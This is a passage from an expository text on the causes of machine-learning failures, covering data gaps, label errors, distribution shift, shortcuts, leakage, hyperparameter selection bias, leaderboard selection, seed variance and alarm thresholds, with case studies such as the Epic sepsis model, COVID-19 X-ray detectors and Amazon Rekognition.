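Gopinath and colleagues interviewed someone who analyses crash data from vehicle fleets. The most violent crashes destroy the hardware that would have recorded them. A team can study 10,000 crashes and believe it understands crashes, but by this person's estimate it is missing the most important 10%, which include 95% of the fatal accidents. Collecting data on another 10,000 crashes in the same way would leave the same gap.

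The factory could have this problem too. Suppose the recorder on each pump uploads its readings at the end of the week, and 15 of the 100 yearly breakdowns flood the pump and destroy the recorder. The database drops any week without readings, so the builders see 85 breakdowns, none of them floods. If the finished system flags 80 of those 85 and none of the floods, it will appear to catch 94% of breakdowns in testing but will actually catch 80%, and the ones it misses are probably the most expensive.

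Gaps in the records can also misdirect people who act on a model's predictions. One team in the data-cascades study, working in India, built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the developers then learned that most past attacks were missing from their data. Patrols that followed the model would have crowded into some areas and left others open to poachers.

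Training data sometimes covers a whole group of people poorly. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, cite evidence that standard detection models recognise light-skinned pedestrians much more reliably than dark-skinned ones. They list unrepresentative training data as one possible cause, along with the builders' choice of performance measure and of loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. A difference in accuracy between groups is therefore a reason to inspect the data, but it doesn't prove that the data is at fault.

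Some teams fill gaps in their data with artificial examples. One practitioner warned Gopinath and colleagues that examples generated from a handful of real ones cluster around them, so the data set grows but still has few examples near the boundary between classes. Another had used artificial scenarios to cover rare events that would be difficult to observe. The two accounts are compatible, because an engineer who knows how a pump floods can write a realistic flooding scenario even when the only records are of dry pumps, which a program working from those records alone can't do.

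### Wrong labels

Small labelling errors do more harm when the event being labelled is rare. Of the factory's 10,000 pump-weeks, 9,900 are healthy. Suppose clerks wrongly mark 2% of those as breakdowns, for instance by typing the wrong pump number. That adds 198 false breakdowns to the 100 true ones, so about two thirds of the recorded breakdowns never happened, even though 98% of the labels are right. Marking 2% of the true breakdowns as healthy would do far less harm, because it would lose only two of them.

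The false labels also spoil the test. A system that flagged all 100 true breakdowns and nothing else would appear to catch only 100 of 298, or 34%, and the managers might well reject it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a program to flag labels that differed from a trained model's predictions, then showed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets, to five paid online workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with a range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of 50 million quick drawings. The true average could be higher, since nobody checked the examples that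 the program had not flagged.

More thorough reviews have found more errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, reports that a trained team of seven relabeled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, so even a correct single label could be arbitrary. The label often reflected the search query that found the picture.

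Even careful relabelling can be disputed. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right.

The standard test for document sorting is RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of every page, which found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The highest published accuracy on this test is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

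### Why random errors average out and systematic errors do not

Many researchers used to think that label errors mattered little when training large neural networks. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues argued for this view in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They trained networks on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and the networks still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

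A network can learn from mostly wrong labels because the correct label is still the most common one. If there are 100 random labels for every correct one, spread over ten digits, each wrong digit gets about ten labels and the true digit gets about 11. With enough examples, a network can detect that difference, and it will predict the most common label for each kind of image.

The same reasoning applies to the pumps. As before, $p(x)$ is the true chance of a breakdown for a pump with readings $x$. Let $a$ be the share of healthy weeks that clerks mark as breakdowns, and $b$ the share of breakdowns they mark as healthy. The breakdown rate in the records is then

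$$q(x) = (1-b)\,p(x) + a\,\big(1 - p(x)\big) = a + (1-a-b)\,p(x)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every pump and add up to less than 1, then $q$ rises whenever $p$ does, so a model trained on the bad labels would still rank the pumps correctly, given enough data. With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0$, worn pumps with a true weekly risk of 5% appear at 6.9%, and sound pumps with a risk of 1% appear at about 3%. The worn pumps still rank higher, but their risk now appears a little over twice that of the sound pumps instead of five times, so the builders need more records to detect the difference. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that noisier labels require larger data sets, which a factory with 100 breakdowns a year can't easily supply.

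Now suppose the same 198 errors all come from the supervisor of line C, who logs some filter changes as breakdowns. The line's 20 pumps contribute 1,000 pump-weeks, 10 of them with true breakdowns. If he mislabels 198 of the other 990 weeks, the records show a breakdown rate of 20.8% on line C and 1% elsewhere, although the true rate is 1% in both cases. The factory's overall share of wrong labels is the same as before, but $a$ is now 20% on line C and zero elsewhere, so the argument about ranking no longer holds. The model will keep sending the engineer to line C. Ten more years of records from the same supervisor would make its predictions more confident, and a test against his labels would appear to confirm them.

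Human labeling errors seem more systematic than random. Northcutt and colleagues had workers check labels in ten test sets and concluded that the errors were mainly systematic. In RVL-CDIP, 83.9% of the documents labeled "letter" that reviewers moved to another category were really memos.

Models do learn such errors. Larson and Leach examined 1,166 test pages that the review had assigned to a different category. LayoutLMv3, a strong model that reads a page's text, layout and image, predicted the original wrong label on 75.8% of them and the corrected one on 15.7%. A simple classifier based on word counts had learned less of the labellers' habits, predicting the wrong label on 56.8% of the pages and the corrected one on 34.6%.

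Northcutt and colleagues had seen the same pattern in images, where larger networks matched the wrong labels more closely than smaller ones did. Correcting the ImageNet labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared, but they calculated that the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled test images rose by 6%. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that errors in the reference answers have already substantially changed the rankings of software that turns questions into database queries.

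Rolnick and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Their networks also tolerated wrong labels that were skewed towards easily confused classes. But in their experiments the correct label remained the most common one for each kind of image, and they scored the networks against clean test labels. Neither condition holds on line C. So the objection works for scattered mistakes in large data sets, but it is weak when the labels come from one department with its own habits.

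### Distribution shift

A model can learn from complete, correctly labelled records and still fail when conditions change or when someone installs it at another site. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, separate data drift, in which the system meets a different mix of cases, from concept drift, in which the old relationship between the inputs and the label stops holding. Probability theory splits the chance of seeing readings $x$ together with outcome $y$ in the same way:

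$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, and concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. If the factory replaces half its pumps with a quieter make, the model receives vibration levels that were rare in its training data, which is data drift. The old records are still true, so the builders mainly need to add new ones. If the factory switches to a grease that lets hot bearings run safely, a temperature that used to signal danger no longer does, which is concept drift. The old records are now misleading, and the builders may have to throw them away.

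The practitioners in the data-cascades study described both kinds. Wind and rain nudged roadside cameras until a system for spotting traffic violations stopped working. A model that compared satellite images before and after storms could mistake new houses or cloud cover for landslides. One healthcare developer worried that a drop of oil on a slide could lead a model to report cancer. Another said that nearly every assumption behind a model of the COVID-19 pandemic had to change between day 1 and day 100.

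The damage depends on what the model relies on. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and date from before 2007. Larson and Leach took models trained on these pages and tested them on about 1,000 pages of the same 16 types from other sources. Models that saw only the image of the page lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy. Models that read the text lost three or four points, presumably because the wording of an invoice has changed less than its appearance.

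### Shortcuts

The RVL-CDIP pages also contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in this data set. During the lawsuits, the companies stamped nearly every page with an identification number. Similar documents often received neighbouring numbers, perhaps because they came from the same filing cabinets. About 99.9% of the numbers on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5.

Larson and Leach tested how well the codes alone predict a page's category by training a classifier on only the position, format and digits of the codes. It chose the right category out of 16 for 69.2% of the pages, compared with about 6% for guessing. CLIP, a general-purpose image model not trained on this data set, was given the whole page and was right for 43.7%.

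They then whited out the codes on the test pages. Donut, one of the most accurate models, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Most other models lost less, and LayoutLMv3 went from 94.8% to 92.7%. When the researchers retrained LayoutLMv3 on pages without codes, it recovered to 94.4%. It had used the codes without needing them, which suggests that a high score on the original pages is weak evidence of whether a model depends on such a cue.

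Shortcuts were especially visible early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hundreds of teams tried to diagnose the disease from chest scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021). They found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after an initial screening, and examined in detail the 62 that met basic quality standards. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

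Several teams chose unsuitable comparison patients. They took their COVID-19 scans from adults and their other pneumonia scans from a public collection of children aged one to five. A model can separate those two groups very accurately by telling children from adults. Other teams used public data sets assembled from several existing ones, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data without the researchers knowing.

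In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) built COVID-19 detectors the way published teams had, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The detectors were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same sources, with an AUC of about 0.99, but the AUC dropped to about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. The researchers then used methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. Besides the lungs, these often included the letters that radiographers place in the corner to mark left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

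The networks did what training had rewarded. Every positive image came from one set of hospitals and every negative image from another, so any trace of the hospital was enough to label an image correctly. Better settings would not have helped. The written task, detecting COVID-19 on an X-ray, was sensible. A defender of the task view could reply that the teams had in effect specified a different task, "tell these two collections apart", but that change came from how the images were collected.

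### Leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing includes information that would not be available when the model is used, so the test result overstates how well the model will perform. Suppose the factory's weekly table has a column for open repair orders, which the office fills in on Friday. If a pump breaks down on Wednesday, the column will show a repair order for that week. A model trained on the finished table learns to predict breakdowns almost perfectly from open orders, but the column is still empty on Monday morning, when the engineer needs the prediction.

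A random split of the records causes another form of leakage. It might put week 31 of pump 12 in the training set and week 32 in the test set. The two weeks look alike, and if the same worn bearing caused trouble in both, the model only has to memorize the pump. Repeatedly tuning a system against the same test set also leaks information, but that problem falls under the choice of settings.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from across the sciences for *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They found reports in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. An online list that they kept up afterwards grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only errors that somebody looked for and reported, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of all papers has leakage.

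Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. They found leakage in these papers. One team, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not meaningfully better than logistic regression.

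Leakage by duplication is easier to measure. Larson and Leach found that at least 35.2% of the RVL-CDIP test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, such as the same order form filled in for another order. Trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on the pages without duplicates. To check whether those pages were simply harder, the researchers also ran image models that had never trained on the data set, and the accuracy of these models hardly changed. Duplicates had therefore inflated the trained models' scores.

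The most consequential case may be a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic supplied the system to hundreds of American hospitals as part of its electronic health records. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the system independently on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and counted only the scores from before the onset of sepsis.

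Epic's sepsis system had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, it raised alarms for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so a doctor would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the system before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of alarms and missed cases, but it could not have improved how the system ranked patients by risk, which the AUC measures independently of the threshold.

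One suspected reason for the poor ranking was that the system had learned from the doctors. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which a doctor places after beginning to suspect an infection. A score that rises at that point will look accurate in the records but give the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same university's hospitals. When they counted scores from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had started to respond.

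That pattern is strong evidence that much of the apparent skill came from the clinicians. Some of the fall was probably unavoidable, since any model does worse with data from only the earliest hours of a stay. Both studies come from one university's hospitals. According to the health news outlet STAT, Epic revised the system in 2022 to rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so these results describe an older version. The revision also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, which changed the task specification.

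### What the data remedies achieve

A label audit is the most direct remedy, but few organisations can afford to check every record. Instead, organisations usually train a model and have people recheck the labels that differ from its predictions. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, an average of 51% of the flagged labels were wrong across the ten test sets, and flagging often reduced the amount of checking by up to 90%.

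Guo measured how well disagreement works on ImageNet. All 66 of the classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those images had a wrong label, against 11.1% of images overall. A checker who starts with them finds errors more than five times as fast as one who picks images at random. But how many of the errors would that checker find in total? Guo gives a formula for the share of wrong labels among the selected images:

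$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ is the share of images selected, and $c$ is the share of all wrong labels that the selection catches. With $\theta = 0.61$, $\pi = 0.111$ and $f = 0.038$, $c$ is about 0.21. The other four fifths of the wrong labels are on images where at least one classifier was marked correct, in many cases because it agreed with the wrong label.

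The method also detects the errors people really make less well than random ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports how well a score computed from a trained model separates wrong labels from right ones. On one set of small images in 100 classes, the AUC was 0.993 when the wrong labels were random and 0.912 when they came from human labellers. An engineer who spoke to Gopinath and colleagues gave a likely reason. His team checked road-lane labels by looking for recordings on which its model did unusually badly. This found many mistakes, but the model had learned from labels of the same kind and missed the mistakes they had in common, just as the method would always miss line C's filter changes.

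People therefore still have to check the data, usually more than once. Volkov and colleagues unexpectedly had to revise their annotation guidelines midway because new edge cases kept turning up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. On difficult images, neither their trained annotators nor a large AI model was good enough alone. When the two disagreed, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time.

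Larson and Leach removed one defect after another from RVL-CDIP, a rare case in which several repairs were measured together. The table gives the accuracy of three models at each stage. ResNet-50 takes only the page image as input, and the word-count classifier takes only the text.

| Condition | LayoutLMv3 | ResNet-50 | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 94.8% | 90.9% | 88.9% |
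| Labels corrected in training and test | 97.5% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Test pages with duplicates also removed | 96.6% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Identification codes also removed | 96.5% | 92.1% | 90.3% |

Correcting the labels raised the scores, and removing the duplicates reversed part of the gain. All 13 retrained models still improved, by a net 0.9 to 2.9 points. That is a modest change for a data set with so many faults, but it understates their effect because the defects had partly cancelled each other out. No one could have known that from the original score. The corrected data set still contains only tobacco industry documents, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model will do on other documents.

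Splitting the data by site and date takes much less work than relabelling it. The factory could train on two years of records from three of its halls and test on the third year in the fourth hall. Pump 12 would never appear in both the training and test sets, and a habit peculiar to one supervisor would no longer help the model in the test. The COVID-19 detectors show how much a test on data from the same source can hide. A split by site doesn't improve a model, though, and it misses any flaw that all the sites share. Reshuffling the records doesn't achieve the same thing. The RVL-CDIP validation set overlaps with the training set almost as much as the test set does, 35.4% against 35.2%, because the duplicates are spread through the whole collection.

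Builders can guard against leakage by recording when each input becomes known and dropping any that arrive after the moment of prediction. For the factory, this takes an afternoon and removes the repair-order column. Checking dates may not be enough, however. In the sepsis studies, an antibiotic order can precede the diagnosis and still come from the doctor's suspicion of sepsis, so builders also have to ask who creates each entry and why. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a standard form on which researchers argue, point by point, that their model is free of leakage. The form is mainly useful because it lets others inspect the argument, and it depends on researchers filling it in honestly and competently.

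Data documentation has the least evidence behind it. The best-known proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021), asks the creators of a data set to record its contents, how they collected it and its intended use. The EU's AI Act sets related duties for high-risk systems. The case for documentation rests mostly on anecdotes, some of them persuasive. A robotics team in the data-cascades study lost four months of medical data because collaborators changed its format without understanding the context. A team working in a Nordic ocean recorded even its lunch breaks in its field notes, and that record later explained an anomaly and saved a large part of the data.

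Documentation also makes an audit possible. The creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of its 16 categories, so Larson and Leach had to write some before they could identify a memo mislabeled as a letter. The factory could write a single page that defines a breakdown, including whether a filter change counts as one, and lists who is responsible for the log on each shift.

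## The view that failures begin with model settings

Two teams with the same task and the same clean records can build systems that behave very differently because they choose different hyperparameters, decision thresholds and product defaults. Researchers in experimental method argue that poor settings make systems worse, and that a team that tries many settings and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how well that setting works.

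### What the settings do

Many models train by minimising a sum of two terms:

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L(w)$ measures how badly the model fits the training examples, and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. If a model has a single weight and a misfit of $(w-2)^2$, it fits the examples best at $w = 2$. With the penalty added, the best weight is $2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 2 when $\lambda$ is 0, 1 when $\lambda$ is 1, and 0.2 when $\lambda$ is 9.

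If $\lambda$ is too small, the pump model can overfit, giving weight to coincidences in last year's records, such as three pumps with odd serial numbers that all failed in March. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model underfits, because the weights shrink towards zero and every pump gets nearly the same score, even one with a grinding bearing.

The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of each step that training takes towards better weights. In the one-weight example without a penalty, each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by $1 - 2\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by 20% per step. At 0.001, it shrinks by only 0.2%, and training may end long before the weight gets close. At 1.1, the weight overshoots further with every step.

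Stopping time works rather like $\lambda$. A model that stops training early has had little time to change its weights, and one that trains for too long starts to fit quirks of the training data. Class weights control how much errors on each class count. With 9,900 healthy pump-weeks and 100 breakdowns, the builders might count every breakdown 99 times so that both classes have the same total weight. This keeps healthy weeks from dominating training, but it also changes what the scores mean, which causes trouble when someone sets the alarm threshold.

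### Settings that join the model to the rules

A hybrid system has more settings, and small changes to them can switch an alarm on or off. Suppose the factory adds an expert's fuzzy rule that a hot bearing is in danger. The expert decides that a bearing starts to become hot at 60°C and is fully hot at 80°C, so a bearing at 72°C is hot to degree 0.6. The learned model gives the same pump a score of 0.02, and the alarm threshold is 0.25.

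If the system averages the two numbers, the result is 0.31 and the alarm goes off. If it multiplies them, the result is 0.012 and the alarm stays off. Builders who trust the model more might give it a weight of 0.8 and the rule a weight of 0.2, which produces 0.136 and again no alarm. They could also keep the plain average and move the boundaries of "hot" to 70°C and 90°C. The bearing is then hot to degree 0.1, the average falls to 0.06, and the alarm stays off even though the model is unchanged.

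Training can also tune these numbers, as in the adaptive neuro-fuzzy systems that Abraham describes. But each number it tunes adds to the risk of overfitting, and the factory has only 100 breakdowns a year to learn from.

### Why the best score is too good

Suppose the builders try 20 configurations, and each would catch 80% of breakdowns in the long run. This share is the sensitivity. The validation year contains 100 breakdowns, so each measured sensitivity has a standard error of

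$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

Some configurations will score 0.76 and others 0.84 through luck alone. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top configuration will score about $0.80 + 1.87 \times 0.04$, or roughly 0.87. Managers who rely on that score will expect to catch 87 out of 100 breakdowns but will catch about 80.

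In practice the gap is usually smaller, because all 20 configurations are tested on the same 100 breakdowns and tend to miss the same difficult ones. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.75$ the gain halves, and the top configuration scores about 0.84.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated data where they knew the right answer. They generated sets of 40 patients, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per patient in place of gene measurements. The numbers were unrelated to the classes, so no classifier could do better than chance.

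They then tuned classifiers by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. They kept the setting with the lowest error. This error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, although the true error was 50%. On more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

Their remedy is nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets some cases aside, an inner loop tunes the settings on the rest, and the tuned classifier predicts the cases set aside. The search is repeated in each round, so the settings are never tested on cases used to choose them. For the first type of classifier, this gave an average error of 54.2%. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because each round trains on 39 patients instead of 40. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and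 classification models* notes that the statistician Stone had already described the procedure, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

A simpler option is for the factory to test the winning configuration on the third year of records. On average it will score its true 80%, give or take the same 4 points of sampling error. This works only once, because if the builders dislike the result and switch to the runner-up, the test year becomes a second validation year, which is a form of leakage.

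Noisy validation data can also lead builders to choose worse settings. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), Cawley and Talbot used a fixed training set of 256 points and tuned a classifier on 100 different validation sets of 64 points each. The models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 validation points, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

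They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. One version used a single hyperparameter for its sensitivity to all the inputs, and the other used a separate one for each input. The second version could match the first exactly if its hyperparameters were all equal, but it was reliably better on only one data set. On a heart disease data set, its error rate was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version, although it had looked better during tuning. A team with few breakdowns to learn from may do best by tuning fewer hyperparameters.

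When Cawley and Talbot tuned once on all the data instead of separately within each round of testing, error rates came out between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points too low. A bias of that size can reverse a ranking of similar algorithms, but it would hardly matter to someone who just wants a working system, such as a factory. The bias was far larger in the gene experiment, which had only 40 patients and thousands of meaningless inputs.

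### Picking winners on public leaderboards

Companies can make the same selection when they compete in a public ranking. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4.

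The team submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size can arise by chance, and a company gains by discarding the lower score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though part of that difference may be real.

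The team's simulations are harder to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The paper also discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Developers can reply that they normally finish with several candidate models and have to choose among them. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. They want a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time, and they want every score published.

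In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) provide a partial defence. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them leave less room for luck than 27 unrelated models would. In the paper's scenarios, 27 versions are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts. An outsider can't easily narrow that range. In one family of models, the versions' answers to individual questions correlated at 0.90, but their overall scores correlated at only 0.46, because a short mathematics test contributed 91% of the random variation in the overall score.

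Yang and Chen also examined another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, testing 394 claims that one model was better than the model just below it. In 391 cases the gap was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even without allowing for private testing. Hidden selection is therefore a minor worry for a buyer comparing adjacent models on that list, because their order is already mostly noise.

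### The luck of a training run

Training also involves chance. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements, such as the starting weights. The choice of seed is arbitrary, but it can change the result.

The effect is especially large in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, reports that results can depend heavily on seeds, hyperparameters and even the scale of the rewards. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) highlights their most surprising finding: when they ran one algorithm ten times with the same hyperparameters and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages could look like the results of two different algorithms. All the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

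According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that, more than half the time, comparisons based on five runs per game on a set of Atari video games detected a difference where none existed. Several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once they allowed for the uncertainty from so few runs.

Chance can also produce models that perform equally well in testing but differently in use. One pump model might rely mainly on vibration and another on temperature, and both might catch 80 of the 100 breakdowns in the test year. If the factory buys a quieter make of pump, the vibration model will start to miss breakdowns, and the builders could not have predicted this from the test results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure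 underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data.

Fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed used in training averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

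In a medical example, ten models screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Accuracy varied more between models on a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models were almost identically calibrated on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

The team also trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between a model's judgements and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it had little relation to the model's accuracy.

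D'Amour and colleagues argue that flawed data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained identically on the same data would share the same defects. But in the image experiment, average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 19.7% when the images were pixelated. Changing the seed typically moved the result by two or three points, while this distribution shift lowered it by 56, so the shift caused most of the loss in accuracy.

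A data-quality researcher could add that testing the retina models on photographs from the new camera would have shown which ones were sound. The study had 287 such photographs. A hospital in that position could train ten models and keep the one that did best on those photographs, although it would again be choosing a model based on a small sample.

### Where to put the alarm threshold

Most of this evidence concerns inflated scores and unreliable rankings, so one could object that settings spoil research comparisons more than they cause accidents. A system that catches 80% of breakdowns instead of the promised 87% is disappointing but still useful. The decision threshold is more likely to cause real harm, because it determines which pumps the engineer hears about.

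The right threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a pump breaks down this week, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a missed breakdown, and count correct decisions as free. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)F < pM$, which rearranges to

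$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed breakdown costs 30, the threshold for raising an alarm is a breakdown probability of 1/31, or about 3%. The common default of 50% is right only when the two mistakes cost the same.

If 200 pump-weeks each carry a 10% risk, 20 will end in a breakdown. With the threshold at 50%, the system raises no alarms and the factory pays 20 × 30 = 600 units. With the threshold at 3%, it raises 200 alarms, of which 180 are false, and the factory pays 180. Small changes in how the costs are counted barely move the threshold. If the engineer's inspection costs 1 unit whether or not the alarm is right, for example, the threshold becomes $F/M$, or 1/30, which is almost the same. The formula assumes that an alarm leads to a repair in time and that someone is free to inspect every flagged pump. A pump just above the threshold is healthy about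 30 times in 31, so the engineer needs to know that most such alarms are false.

The formula requires calibrated scores, and class weights can ruin the calibration. If the builders count each breakdown 99 times, a well-fitted model will multiply the odds of a breakdown by 99:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 99 \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p'$ is the score the model now gives. A pump with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 50%. Applying the 3% threshold to these scores will set off alarms for every pump with a true risk above about 0.03%, which is probably nearly every pump every week. The right threshold for the distorted scores is about 77%.

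Builders can correct the scores by dividing the odds by 99 or by recalibrating on validation records in their natural proportions. The average of a model score and a degree of "hot" also needs recalibrating, because a degree of "hot" is not a probability.

### Amazon's 80 percent default

A public dispute in 2018 was about such a threshold. Snow (2018), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reported that Amazon's face-matching tool, Rekognition, had wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with photographs of people who had been arrested. The ACLU had compared all 535 members with 25,000 police photographs for $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. The ACLU used the tool's default threshold, which accepted any match with a confidence of 80% or more. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people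 of colour, as Suppe (2018) noted in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*.

Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon, blamed the default threshold, saying that it was wrong for this use and that Amazon recommended 99% to the police. The ACLU answered that Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold for verifying users by their faces, and that the company had in effect admitted its product was dangerous "out of the box". ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that in 2017 Amazon and an Oregon county jointly published instructions for searching arrest photographs with an 85% threshold.

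Both sides had a point, because a setting of 80% could be reasonable for verifying a user and still be far too low for a search. About 5% of the members' searches produced a false match, but each search involved 25,000 comparisons. If every comparison were equally likely to produce an error, the error rate per comparison would be about two in a million. A phone that compares a face only with its owner's would therefore rarely unlock for a stranger. This rate is only an average, because the skewed results show that the risk of error was not the same for everyone.

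The word "confidence" probably added to the confusion, because it suggests that a match scored at 80% has an 80% chance of being correct. If that were so, the 28 wrong matches at or above that level should have come with at least 112 correct ones, and it is hard to believe that the police photographs included so many members of Congress.

Amazon's explanation supports the settings view, but it doesn't absolve Amazon, which chose the default and helped publish the 85% example. Someone who thinks failures begin with the choice of task could add that nobody can set a sensible threshold before deciding whether the tool is for unlocking phones or finding suspects. The ACLU's result came from a test, so it shows what could happen to a person under investigation but doesn't document a wrongful arrest.

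### A changed default in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* provides better evidence about settings in use, as the developer's own account of a product that got worse. In Claude Code, Anthropic's language model Claude writes and edits software, and an "effort" setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had found medium effort slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks.

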